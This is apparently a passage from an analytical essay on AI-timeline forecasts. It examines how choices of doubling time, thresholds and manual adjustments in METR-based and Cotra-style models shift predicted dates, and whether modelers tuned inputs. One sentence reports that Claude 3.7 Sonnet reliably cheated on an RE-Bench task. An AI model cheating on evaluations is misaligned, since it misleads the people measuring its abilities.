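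The simulation did not use the fitted curve. Each forecaster had supplied a separate range of dates. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The group said the fit had informed these ranges, and the group clarified the text. It also largely agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench stage served no purpose, and dropped the stage from the later model.

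The gaps were direct estimates too. Lifland's medians for them add up to about 43 months of progress at the 2024 rate, Jurkovic's to 33, and those of the professional forecasters at FutureSearch to 75. The model's median dates were 2028, 2027 and 2032 respectively. Dividing the forecast into more parts made the reasoning easier to inspect, but Zvi thought so many guesses about future technology might not improve on one general guess. Titotal also found that Lifland's estimate for large codebases assumed a doubling time of three months at a stage when it would already have fallen to just over one month on the faster curve. The group conceded that the estimate and the curve might be inconsistent.

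### Which years to extend

A modeler who settles on a plain exponential still has to choose its slope. Lifland and Jurkovic had METR's doubling times of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months for 2024 onward, and a doubling time of 2.5 months on another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. They weighed the longer and more reliable trend against the more recent one and chose 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. On the exponential curve, Lifland's 16.3 doublings take 4.8 years at 3.5 months each, 6.1 years at 4.5 months and 9.5 years at seven months.

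Titotal thought that a forecast reaching years ahead should use the long-run rate, because the recent speedup might be temporary. Zvi objected that this assumes there is a normal rate to return to. There are too few measurements to settle the disagreement.

The choice of starting day can matter as much as the choice of years. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, up from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February gives a doubling time of about seven months, in line with the long-run trend. The AI Futures Project also counted from 1 April, when its simulations began, and got about four months, in line with the recent trend. However, it counted 3.2 months between 1 April and GPT-5's release instead of 4.2, and correcting this gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. By December 2025, the group's median estimate of the doubling time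 had risen from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6.

Modelers face the same choice with METR's newer data. In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and every 196 days since 2019. The best AI system of February 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which would have to double 7.4 times to reach a work-year of 2,000 hours.

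| Data used | Doubling time | Years to a work-year, exponential | Years if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 4.0 | 2.9 |

The exponential curve reaches a horizon of one work-year in late 2027 with the shortest window and in early 2030 with the longest. At this distance, the choice of window moves the date more than the choice between the two curves does.

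### How the measurement itself depends on choices

The horizons that modelers extend already depend on judgments about what success rate to require and whose working speed sets the length of a task. METR found that requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizon about five times shorter. This delays any given horizon by 2.3 doublings, or between seven and 15 months at the doubling times in the table. The AI Futures Project estimates that timing top experts instead of METR's actual test-takers would shorten horizons by perhaps another factor of five.

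METR also has to fit a statistical model to the test results. In March 2026 it corrected that model, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%. A 20% cut delays a forecast by only one to two months if the doubling time stays the same. But a correction that affects recent systems more than old ones also lengthens the doubling time, which delays every later doubling.

AI systems sometimes cheat on tests, and someone has to decide how to score those runs. Lifland and Jurkovic left one task out of their RE-Bench scores because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it and METR had not found a prompt that stopped the cheating. A system's measured ability is higher if such runs count as successes than if they count as failures. A scoring rule that doubled the latest time horizon would make the forecast date three to six and a half months earlier, and earlier still if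 it also made the recent trend look steeper.

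## Changing the threshold and adjusting the result

To get a date from a curve, the modeler has to choose which point on it counts as the event, then decide whether to believe the resulting date. Both choices come at the end of the modeling, when it is easy to see how each option would change the result.

Better measurements may not settle the choice of threshold. Two forecasters can expect the same test scores and still disagree about the date because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI start-up Mechanize.

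### From effective compute to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model behind *AI 2027* at the end of December 2025. Its first milestone is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the simulation, this means that AI systems using 5% of the company's computing power get as much coding done as its human coders would without AI. The model reaches a date in five steps:

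1. Project the leading company's computing power and research staff.
2. Convert METR's trend in time horizons from calendar dates to effective compute, so that horizons grow more slowly if the supply of compute does.
3. Choose the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs, and extend the trend to find the effective compute at which AI systems reach it.
4. Draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do. It has to match an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today and reach 100% at the effective compute found in step 3.
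5. Add the AI systems' coding to the human researchers' work. Algorithms then improve faster, though a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the gain.

The threshold in step 3 therefore affects the date in two ways. A longer required horizon puts the milestone further away and stretches the curve in step 4, so AI helps researchers less along the way.

The group says only some of the inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33. Its author objected that one of the 33, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

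### One model, two thresholds

Each author enters his own values in the model. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median of mid-2028 for the automated coder, and Lifland had a median of mid-2030.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree most visibly about the threshold. When the model came out, Kokotajlo's median requirement was a horizon of three years of work, and Lifland's was about 125 years. These are 5.4 doublings apart, which would take 30 months at the 5.5 months per doubling that both then assumed. If each doubling instead takes 8% less time than the one before, starting from GPT-5's 26-minute horizon in August 2025, those 5.4 doublings take about eight months.

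Kokotajlo was far from sure of his own figure. He wondered whether an automated coder would need a time horizon of only one month or as much as 100 years. That range covers more than ten doublings, which would take nearly five years at a constant doubling time of 5.5 months.

The appropriate threshold also depends on the curve. When Kokotajlo replaced his accelerating curve with an exponential and changed nothing else, the forecast for the automated coder moved back five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, the exponential gave 2030. But he doubted that he should have kept the same threshold in these runs. An exponential never reaches an infinite horizon, so using one requires a different interpretation of the time horizon and perhaps a different threshold. A modeler could therefore switch to a slower curve, lower the threshold to suit it, and end up near the original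 date, and could defend each change.

### The output and the forecast

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) separates the model's raw outputs from the group members' all-things-considered forecasts, the dates they believe after adjusting for what the model leaves out. The table compares the two. TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

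| Author, milestone and date of forecast | Model's output | Author's forecast | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, superhuman coder, April 2025 | December 2028 | 2030 | Possible mistakes and missing factors; other methods gave later dates |
| Lifland, automated coder, December 2025 | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Unknown mistakes; possible shortage of training data |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder, December 2025 | Late 2029 | Late 2029, with a wider range | Reasons to move in both directions |
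| Lifland, TED-AI, January 2026 | Mid-2036 | January 2035 | Model omits automated hardware research and wider economic automation |

Some evidence supports Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes. He first made it for the *AI 2027* model, and corrections to that model later moved its date in the direction he had guessed. He made a smaller allowance in December because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. Still, the possibility of unknown mistakes isn't enough to determine whether to add six months or three years. Lifland published a list of the adjustments he had considered, so readers can at least see the arguments he weighed.

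His two adjustments to the new model also go in opposite directions. In the raw output, TED-AI arrives between five and six years after the automated coder, while in his own forecast it arrives two and a half years after. His manual adjustments remove more than half of the interval, so his view of how fast AI progresses after the automated coder depends heavily on factors outside the model.

Kokotajlo's intuition that the automated coder was less than five years away clashed with the model. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and kept the model's median, but he gave more probability to both extremes, with a 9% chance by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050.

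Authors also choose which summary of the output to publish. The most likely year, the median of many runs and the date from a single run with median inputs can differ considerably. Several newspapers compared the group's most likely year from April 2025 (2027) with a later median, which made the change in its views look larger than it was.

### Three years become one

Three months after publishing the model, the group moved both authors' dates earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032, slightly earlier than the mid-2032 he had given in December, to mid-2030. The group listed these changes to the time-horizon inputs:

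- It switched to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons, which shows a faster trend.
- It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They cited METR's new version, the new results and their own further analysis of older ones.
- Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

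The group also updated its estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding.

Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings. At a constant four months per doubling, this shortens the timeline by about six months, a third of Kokotajlo's shift. The next table shows the combined effect of the threshold and the doubling time, starting from GPT-5's 26-minute time horizon in August 2025 and excluding any speedup from AI research.

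| Doubling time and required horizon | Exponential | Each doubling 8% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months, three years | November 2031 | July 2029 |
| 5.5 months, one year | March 2031 | April 2029 |
| 4 months, three years | March 2030 | June 2028 |
| 4 months, one year | August 2029 | April 2028 |

On the accelerating curve, which is closer to the one Kokotajlo uses, the lower threshold brings the date forward by two or three months, while the shorter doubling time brings it forward by about a year. Most of his revision therefore probably came from the shorter doubling time, which is the change that METR's measurements support best.

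The threshold cut is harder to assess because the update's short explanation fits two readings. The cut makes sense if Opus 4.6 was more useful in real work than Kokotajlo had expected from a system with its time horizon, since his estimate of the horizon needed to replace engineers would have been too high. But if he was impressed by its ability to complete long tasks, he counted the same evidence twice, because its measured horizon was already included in the trend.

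Commenting on a forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader inferred that the forecasts were fairly sensitive to how impressive new models seemed overall and slightly sensitive to the opinions of people at AI companies. One of the authors replied that this was basically correct. The group had said that some company researchers it respects expect automated AI research even sooner, but that it gave such claims little weight.

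### Replacing the time horizon

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project considered the threshold a huge weakness of its method, because it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It added two other ways to estimate the effective compute at which the milestone arrives. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

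The group assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift at the automated coder and D the doubling time, then

months to wait = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2x today and 20x at the automated coder, with a doubling time of five months. Reaching the automated coder takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 counting from August 2026. The full model's median at the automated coder is 32x, but he lowered it to 20x because AI systems can do coding tasks in less efficient ways than people. The table shows how the wait in months depends on the threshold and on today's uplift.

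| Uplift today | Automated coder at 20x | Automated coder at 32x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 33 months | 36 months |
| 2x | 21 months | 25 months |
| 4x | 13 months | 17 months |

With the new method, the threshold, which nobody can define well, changes the result by less than four months, but the result still varies by more than a year and a half with the estimate of today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. The three values in the first column come from the group's discussion. METR found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x in a study but thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4x, but the group thinks employees there probably overestimate the uplift.

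The doubling time is uncertain too. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies that the uplift minus one doubled about every two months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. The group lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the model in the later survey was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

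For the revenue method, the group has to guess how much a leading company will earn when the automated coder arrives. Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown tenfold each year, but the group expects growth to slow and uses medians of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

All three methods gave similar dates, and the group's forecasts moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. In a footnote, the group concedes that its members may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. It adds that they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs. The methods also aren't fully independent, because they share projections of computing power and staff, and the same people judged all the thresholds.

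The authors also kept adjusting the output by hand. Lifland gave the same two reasons as in December for a later date. In his first forecast, Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, because the model seemed too confident. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because he judged that events were moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

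The event being forecast has also changed, though less visibly. The forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. The group's earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, although some authors had not been allowing for them. The new condition makes a forecast date harder to prove wrong, because if the milestone comes late, people can disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or development was held back.

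### Cotra's lower bar

Cotra had lowered a threshold four years earlier. In August 2022, she moved her personal median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040, and her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated that, for this to be justified, what she had learned and worked out since 2020 had to be about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. She gave these reasons, roughly in order of importance:

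- **A lower bar.** She had pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of machine learning research would be enough.
- **Less need for fast learning.** Such a system might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main reason to expect long training horizons.
- **A language-model anchor.** She gave significant weight to the cost of scaling a language model to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second instead of the short-horizon median of 32 seconds.
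- **Feedback.** Investment and early AI systems could speed up research, as Davidson was then modeling.
- **Events.** Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations.
- **A correction.** She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

She lowered the bar but still defined TAI by its effect on the world. She argued that the easier milestone would soon lead to the harder one. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the work ten times faster would cut that to about one. Someone who doubts this speedup has no reason to accept the lower bar.

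She said that most of the change came from thinking and talking to people, not from events. This fits the arithmetic, since at growth of 3.6x a year, correcting the price of computation shifts the forecast by less than two years. Her first three reasons could easily account for more, because they all favor anchors with lower compute requirements. In the simplified version of her model, moving 30 percentage points of weight from the medium to the short horizon brings the median forward by seven years.

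Cotra also set the final probabilities by hand. Readers noticed that the numbers implied a 10% chance by 2026, only 5 more points by 2030 and then 20 more by 2036, and several thought the dip between 2026 and 2030 made little sense. She had warned that her numbers were volatile, and she acknowledged that different wording or a different day might have produced different ones. Readers also questioned the sharp drop in yearly probability after 2040, which she defended by arguing that spending on training can't keep growing so fast.

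### What separates a revision from tuning

A modeler who changes an input and gets an earlier date may have made the change because she learned something or because she wanted that date. Readers can better judge which if they know whether she said beforehand what would change her mind, whether the evidence could have led her to a later date, and which other changes she considered and rejected.

Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time is well supported. In December 2025, he wrote that he would move toward earlier dates if time horizons kept growing at the same pace or faster, though he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. METR's next measurements could have shown a slowdown but did not. He had also said in advance that he would treat revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for earlier dates and growth of twofold or less as evidence for later ones.

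His lower threshold does less well. He had said that the requirement was very uncertain, but he had not said what an AI system would have to do for him to lower it. A disappointing model might have led him to raise it, but nobody had defined how to measure impressiveness. He also gave no reason for choosing one year rather than six months or two years.

He had also written in December that, because of private information, he expected his next revision to be toward earlier dates. A forecaster who can predict the direction of his next revision should normally have made part of it already. Readers can't check private information either, so they can't tell how much of the shift that followed it explains.

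Cotra's revision can't pass the first test, because she couldn't have put an argument she hadn't thought of on a list of evidence to watch for. Changing a forecast after finding a mistake in one's reasoning is still legitimate, but it matters whether she would have been as receptive to an argument for a later date. She did accept one such argument, based on Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 finding that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to a model's size. This is faster growth than she had assumed, so a system of the size she expected would need more data. But she judged her reasons for later dates to be much weaker overall than her reasons for earlier ones.

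The AI Futures Project's revised model is a clearer case of reasoning that moved a date later. With Lifland's median inputs and an accelerating curve, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. Only about seven months of the delay came from slower growth in measured time horizons. About two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before the milestone, partly because the group had not properly accounted for diminishing returns. The revision is hard to explain as tuning toward the dates in *AI 2027*, since it made the group's best-known forecast look too early.

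A dated record makes such comparisons possible. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025 and had moved to December 2030 by January 2026. In April it moved about a year and a half earlier. These shifts in both directions are evidence that he was not adjusting his forecast to fit a fixed date, but he could still have been following prevailing opinion. Lifland's record includes his reasons for most changes, but he wrote that he had forgotten exactly why he made the move to 2038 that he reported in January 2024.

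## Whether the intuition came before the parameters

A record of revisions starts when a modeler first publishes a date, so it can't show what date she expected while choosing the original inputs. Most of the evidence about that earlier expectation is testimony from modelers, their colleagues and their critics. The argument over whether the intuition came first began with Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue about forecasts based on biology.

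### The charge

The dialogue's characters are imaginary versions of forecasters. The first, in 1988, is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who puts the brain's speed at 10¹³ operations per second, extrapolates the growth of supercomputers and predicts strong AI around 2010. A later character, "OpenPhil", defends the report Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy. When OpenPhil gives the report's median of 2050, the Yudkowsky character cites a rule he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. He says he had wondered which "tunable underdetermined parameters" let the model hit the "psychologically overdetermined" figure of thirty years so exactly.

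The strong charge is that the evidence did not determine the inputs, and the modelers' psychology had already determined the answer. Yudkowsky wrote the line in which the OpenPhil character grants that "we unwittingly chose" exactly the median Platt predicted, so it is not testimony about how Cotra worked.

Yudkowsky's other main objection doesn't depend on tuning. He argues that the timing of AGI depends on the supply of computing power, the state of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, and the amount of computing power AGI would take at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the first, and supercomputers reached his target in 2008, two years early. But Yudkowsky thinks people know almost nothing about the third. If so, even an honest estimate based on the brain is uninformative. A modeler could still have picked her inputs to suit a date even if Yudkowsky is wrong about this.

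In his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that events so far count against this second objection. He had read Yudkowsky as predicting a new paradigm that would make the calculation irrelevant, and by 2026 he saw none. That supports Cotra's framework but is little evidence of how she chose her inputs.

Platt's rule also describes recent forecasts poorly. Even Cotra's unrounded figure, 2053, was 33 years ahead. The forecasts in this table are for somewhat different events, from AGI to TAI, but the rule should cover all of them.

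| Forecast | Year made | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | about 2010 | 22 |
| Cotra's model | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| Davidson's prior | 2021 | after 2100 | more than 79 |
| Karnofsky's own median | 2021 | about 2060 | about 40 |
| Hobbhahn's version of Cotra's model | 2022 | 2036 | 14 |
| Cotra's own revised median | 2022 | about 2040 | 18 |
| Davidson's compute-centric model | 2023 | 2043 | 20 |

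A looser version of the charge could still be true. Modelers may follow the opinion of people around them instead of placing the date a fixed number of years away. Their dates would then move closer as that opinion changed, which is compatible with the last three rows.

### A distance that stays the same

Forecast dates can also keep moving later without any psychological cause. Cotra estimated how far AI systems lag behind the brain partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander relayed a point from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons had little to do with the AI algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

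If so, modelers in different years would estimate the same compute requirement for the algorithms of their own day, although better algorithms should have lowered it. Each new forecast would then be later than the last by

delay = years between forecasts × log(a) / log(g)

where a is the yearly gain from algorithms and g is the total yearly growth in effective compute. With a at 1.3 and g at 3.6, roughly Cotra's averages for the first fifteen years of her forecast, the date recedes by about two years per decade. Platt's rule requires ten, so this flaw explains only a small part of the pattern.

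Alexander asked whether everyone had missed the point, but Filan had raised it with Cotra in their 2021 interview. She agreed that someone could have made the basic argument in 1950 or 1960 and centered the estimate in the same place. She had tried to allow for this by considering how human inventions have been catching up with nature, as cameras have with eyes. She had also made the distribution for the size of a transformative system wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would not change the overall picture. She therefore chose that width partly for its effect on the result, though she wanted stability rather than a particular date.

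### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied to the dialogue soon after it appeared. He spent much of his reply on the relevance of biology, arguing that the model roughly bounds the date rather than pinpointing it. He also discussed Platt's rule that forecasts place AI about thirty years away. Barnett had collected past forecasts and thought they fit the rule well enough for a half-joking law. Karnofsky looked at the same data and thought a trend line would have predicted a longer wait than Cotra's forecast did.

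He would have accepted a softer complaint, that the report's answer of "a few decades" is suspicious because forecasters have been saying that for decades. But that complaint is weaker evidence that the model was tuned. Suppose an untuned median was equally likely to fall anywhere between 2040 and 2090, the medians of Cotra's aggressive and conservative versions. It would have a 12% chance of landing within three years of 2050, while a model tuned to Platt's rule would certainly land there. Someone who had put the chance of tuning at 10% should then raise it to about 48%. If the rule only requires a forecast of 20 to 50 years, an untuned median has a 60% chance of fitting it, and the 10% rises only to about 16%.

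Karnofsky answered the softer complaint by arguing that "a few decades" had been a good forecast. He expected TAI around 2060, and by that standard Moravec had done much better than the many people who assumed it wasn't coming. This defends the accuracy of such forecasts but doesn't explain where they came from. A forecaster who repeated the prevailing figure would deserve the same credit.

He also pointed out that people who used Cotra's report did not all end up at thirty years. His own median was forty years away, and he knew several people who read the analysis and put theirs at fifteen or less. This shows that the model does not force a particular answer. It also supports the weak charge, because it is what one would expect if each reader adjusted the inputs until the date looked right.

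His most useful disclosure was that he and Cotra, he more than she, tend to deliberately shift their forecasts later because extraordinary claims carry a burden of proof. Going by the report alone, he wrote, they would have found earlier dates more reasonable. Cotra described something similar in her report. She thought there were good reasons to treat her model's probabilities as too low, since someone might find a cheaper route to TAI than the one she had modeled. She still used them as a central estimate after, in her words, "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations".

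Conventional opinion therefore influenced how they read the output, as they acknowledged. The direction of that influence fits Yudkowsky's suspicion. But a stated adjustment after the calculation differs from tuning the inputs, because readers who disagree with it can remove it.

### Kokotajlo's 2030

The argument resumed four years later, when Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked people to challenge his account of the funder's history. A commenter asked whether Yudkowsky saw any value in Kokotajlo's later work, which argued for early dates and, the commenter believed, built directly on Cotra's. Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw it that way. He recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each parameter to what he thought more correct, and arriving at a median of about 2030.

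Yudkowsky replied that if biological anchors could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, Kokotajlo might as well "admit that the intuition comes first". Kokotajlo disagreed. He thought playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, though it was hard to attribute the change exactly. He accepted that people tend to fit models to their intuitions. He saw models as tools for articulating, refining and sometimes changing intuitions, but said "the intuitions still play a central role" and promised to emphasize this more in future releases.

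"Equally well" overstates how easily the spreadsheet gives 2030. With growth of 3.6x a year, effective compute reaches only about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then. In the simplified version of Cotra's model, Kokotajlo would have had to do one of these things to move the median to 2030:

- lower the median requirement by almost six orders of magnitude
- raise growth to about 14x a year
- lower the requirement by three orders of magnitude and raise growth to about 7x a year

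Even Cotra's aggressive version had a median of about 2040, so he had to reject some of her judgments outright. When people asked about his timelines, he used to explain that he disagreed with her about the compute requirement, which he thought should be much lower and might also fall faster.

Yudkowsky's inference also conflates hunches about inputs, such as how much computation a brain-like system needs, with hunches about the date. Two people with different hunches about the inputs will get different dates from the same spreadsheet even if neither has a date in mind. Another commenter made a similar point with the Drake equation, which multiplies uncertain factors to estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy. Drake's inputs allowed anything from a thousand to a hundred million civilizations, but that doesn't make the equation wrong.

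Kokotajlo described using the first kind of intuition, and tuning requires the second. But a spreadsheet shows the new date after every change, so a hunch about the date can easily influence the next judgment about an input. He was also recalling, with hedges, something he had done years earlier. A forecast he had written down before opening the spreadsheet would be better evidence, but he didn't offer one in the exchange.

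### Whether she would have changed something else

Alexander's retrospective traced most of Cotra's error to a single input, algorithmic progress. A commenter suggested instead that social pressure had more or less settled the conclusion in advance. In that case, if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted other inputs to keep a date that sounded reasonable. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceit. He suspected the same of Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of hers who had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5%.

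As evidence, the commenter noted that both had later revised their estimates in the direction that opinion around them was moving. Cotra had attributed her 2022 revision mostly to thinking and conversation, so he saw no clear reason for it to go the same way as opinion. He conceded that both revisions came before the largest shift in opinion, which happened when ChatGPT was released.

Alexander replied that looking into the matter had made him believe this less. He said that Cotra had little freedom with her input for algorithmic progress, because she had used the only study that existed, and that her other inputs were roughly right. Even if she had rounded the study's figure in the other direction, her date would still have been far too late.

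Both arguments are weaker than they sound. His own retrospective quotes Cotra on a second study, by Grace. Rounding the other way would have kept the date late only because Cotra capped the total gain from algorithms. When Filan asked about the caps, she said she had "basically made up" the values, with nothing to go on, so she did have room to choose.

The commenter used her 2022 revision to make the same point. It listed about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in 2020. This answers Alexander's claim that she had little freedom, but it doesn't show that she would have used that freedom to preserve a particular date. The commenter admitted that his hypothesis was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

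Guesses about forecasters' motives don't help much, because people can find a motive for bias in either direction. One reader had long assumed that forecasters were biased toward early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI, but now thought they were biased toward late ones. Another had repeatedly found that judging forecasts by the forecasters' supposed motives was easy to justify but misleading.

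### What Cotra expected and what she checked

Cotra's interview with Filan is the fullest account any of these modelers has given of using intuition to set and check inputs. She described expectations she had before finishing the report. Open Philanthropy already suspected that TAI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and was provisionally acting on that estimate. The report was partly meant to find out whether there was a good case for it, which would also help persuade others. Her best guess for the probability of TAI by 2036 came out at 18%.

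Her other expectation was about the shape of the forecast. In her experience, people either expected AI any day or thought it was about seventy years away. She had always believed they should spread their probability more evenly, and she thought the report gave more justification for a distribution with a single hump. A weighted average of six overlapping guesses, with the most weight near the middle, produces that shape.

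She called choosing the weights "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". To check them, she gave every anchor the same weight and compared the result with the result from her own weights. She would have been "nervous" if the two had looked very different. She also tried equal weights on the three horizon anchors alone. Both checks gave similar medians. When Filan asked, she agreed that equal weights gave quite different probabilities for the next five and ten years.

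The agreement on the median is to be expected. If each anchor is treated as a single point at its median and 10% stays on "none of these", equal weights put 45% of the probability below the medium-horizon requirement and 15% on it, so the median doesn't move. Equal weights on the three horizon anchors give the same answer because the medium horizon is the middle one. These checks test for lopsided weights, but they can't detect a bias in which anchors she included or where she placed them.

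Her intuition about markets had a larger effect, because it led her to give less probability to the lowest compute requirements. She told Filan that if training a transformative system cost $1 million, somebody would almost certainly have done it already, while a cost in the tens of billions might plausibly have put everyone off. She also expected lucrative applications to appear before TAI did. She said that without these assumptions her dates would have been at least about five years earlier, and perhaps ten. People who expected AI within five years complained that she was ruling out their view in advance, and she agreed that she "sort of" was, though not absolutely.

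Of everything she disclosed, this comes closest to tuning. She lowered the probability of some inputs because they implied that TAI could already exist or would soon. But she based this on the observation that TAI had not arrived and few products suggested it was near. She still had to choose how much to infer from that, and five to ten years is a lot to rest on one judgment about how efficiently investors behave.

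She also compared her results with surveys of researchers, Davidson's prior and the long-run history of economic growth, and said she would worry about large divergences from the last two. As she remembered it, the survey she trusted most gave even odds by 2050 or 2060, close to her own median, although she thought its respondents had not considered the question very carefully. Davidson's prior gave a much lower chance by 2100 than her model did, and she didn't lower her estimate to match.

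Checks like these can pull a forecast toward the modeler's expectation even when she is sincere. Suppose a modeler expects 2050 and her first attempt could give any date from 2030 to 2070. She looks for mistakes only if the result is more than ten years from 2050, and correcting them halves the distance. Her published date will always fall between 2040 and 2060. Each correction may be justified on its own, but she would also have found errors in the other direction if she had checked the unsurprising results as carefully. Cotra's remark about being nervous is compatible with this bias, though it does not show that she ever changed a weight because of it.

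### The employer's part

Yudkowsky blamed Open Philanthropy, the funder, more than he blamed Cotra. In the 2025 discussion he said he disapproved of blaming people whom an organization had selected or given incentives to hold an opinion. On this version of the charge, Cotra need not have tuned anything, because Open Philanthropy could have picked a researcher who would sincerely reach an acceptable conclusion. Her honesty about her methods would then not be evidence against the charge. Yudkowsky had a stake in the matter, since he believed that views like hers had determined his own institute's chances of getting money from Open Philanthropy.

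In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at a center OpenPhil funded pointed out that only one of OpenPhil's three main reports gave a median about thirty years away. Davidson's prior gave a much later median, and his compute-centric model gave an earlier one. The compute-centric report appeared two months after ChatGPT, but someone who had worked on its engineering replied that the basic model and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that a nearly final report was ready well before ChatGPT came out. This is evidence against the cynical explanation that OpenPhil had waited until early dates were respectable.

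This is good evidence that the organization let its researchers reach different dates, but weaker evidence that it welcomed all dates equally, since Davidson's 2043 was still two decades away. Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy who took early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that saying so openly would convince others that AI was important to build, but not that it was dangerous. Cotra told Filan that she left her report as a draft partly because people she respected thought a polished version might attract investment in AI. Such worries can affect which forecasts the public hears about even if nobody adjusts a model's inputs.

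Her assumption of a $1 billion training run in 2025 doesn't look like an attempt to sound respectable, at least to people outside her circle. According to a commenter in a copy of the same discussion, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) predicted in 2022 that the largest runs would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030. An author who wanted to sound respectable to outsiders could have chosen a much lower figure, which would also have produced a later date.

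### Evidence that could tell the difference

Much of what critics cite would be likely whether or not modelers tuned their dates. The table compares the two cases.

| Observation | If modelers tuned their dates | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| The date is close to what the modeler or her colleagues expected | Expected | Likely, because both rest on the same facts |
| Judgment settles many inputs | Expected | Expected where data are missing |
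| Revisions follow prevailing opinion | Expected | Likely, because both respond to the same arguments and events |
| The modeler corrects an input and lets the date move | Unlikely, unless the new date is also welcome | Expected |
| The modeler accepts a date that conflicts with her intuition | Unlikely | Expected from time to time |
| The modeler offsets a correction by changing something unrelated | Expected | Unlikely |

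The first three rows contain most of the evidence against Cotra. Her 2022 revision belongs in the third row because people pick up both good arguments and their friends' views through conversation.

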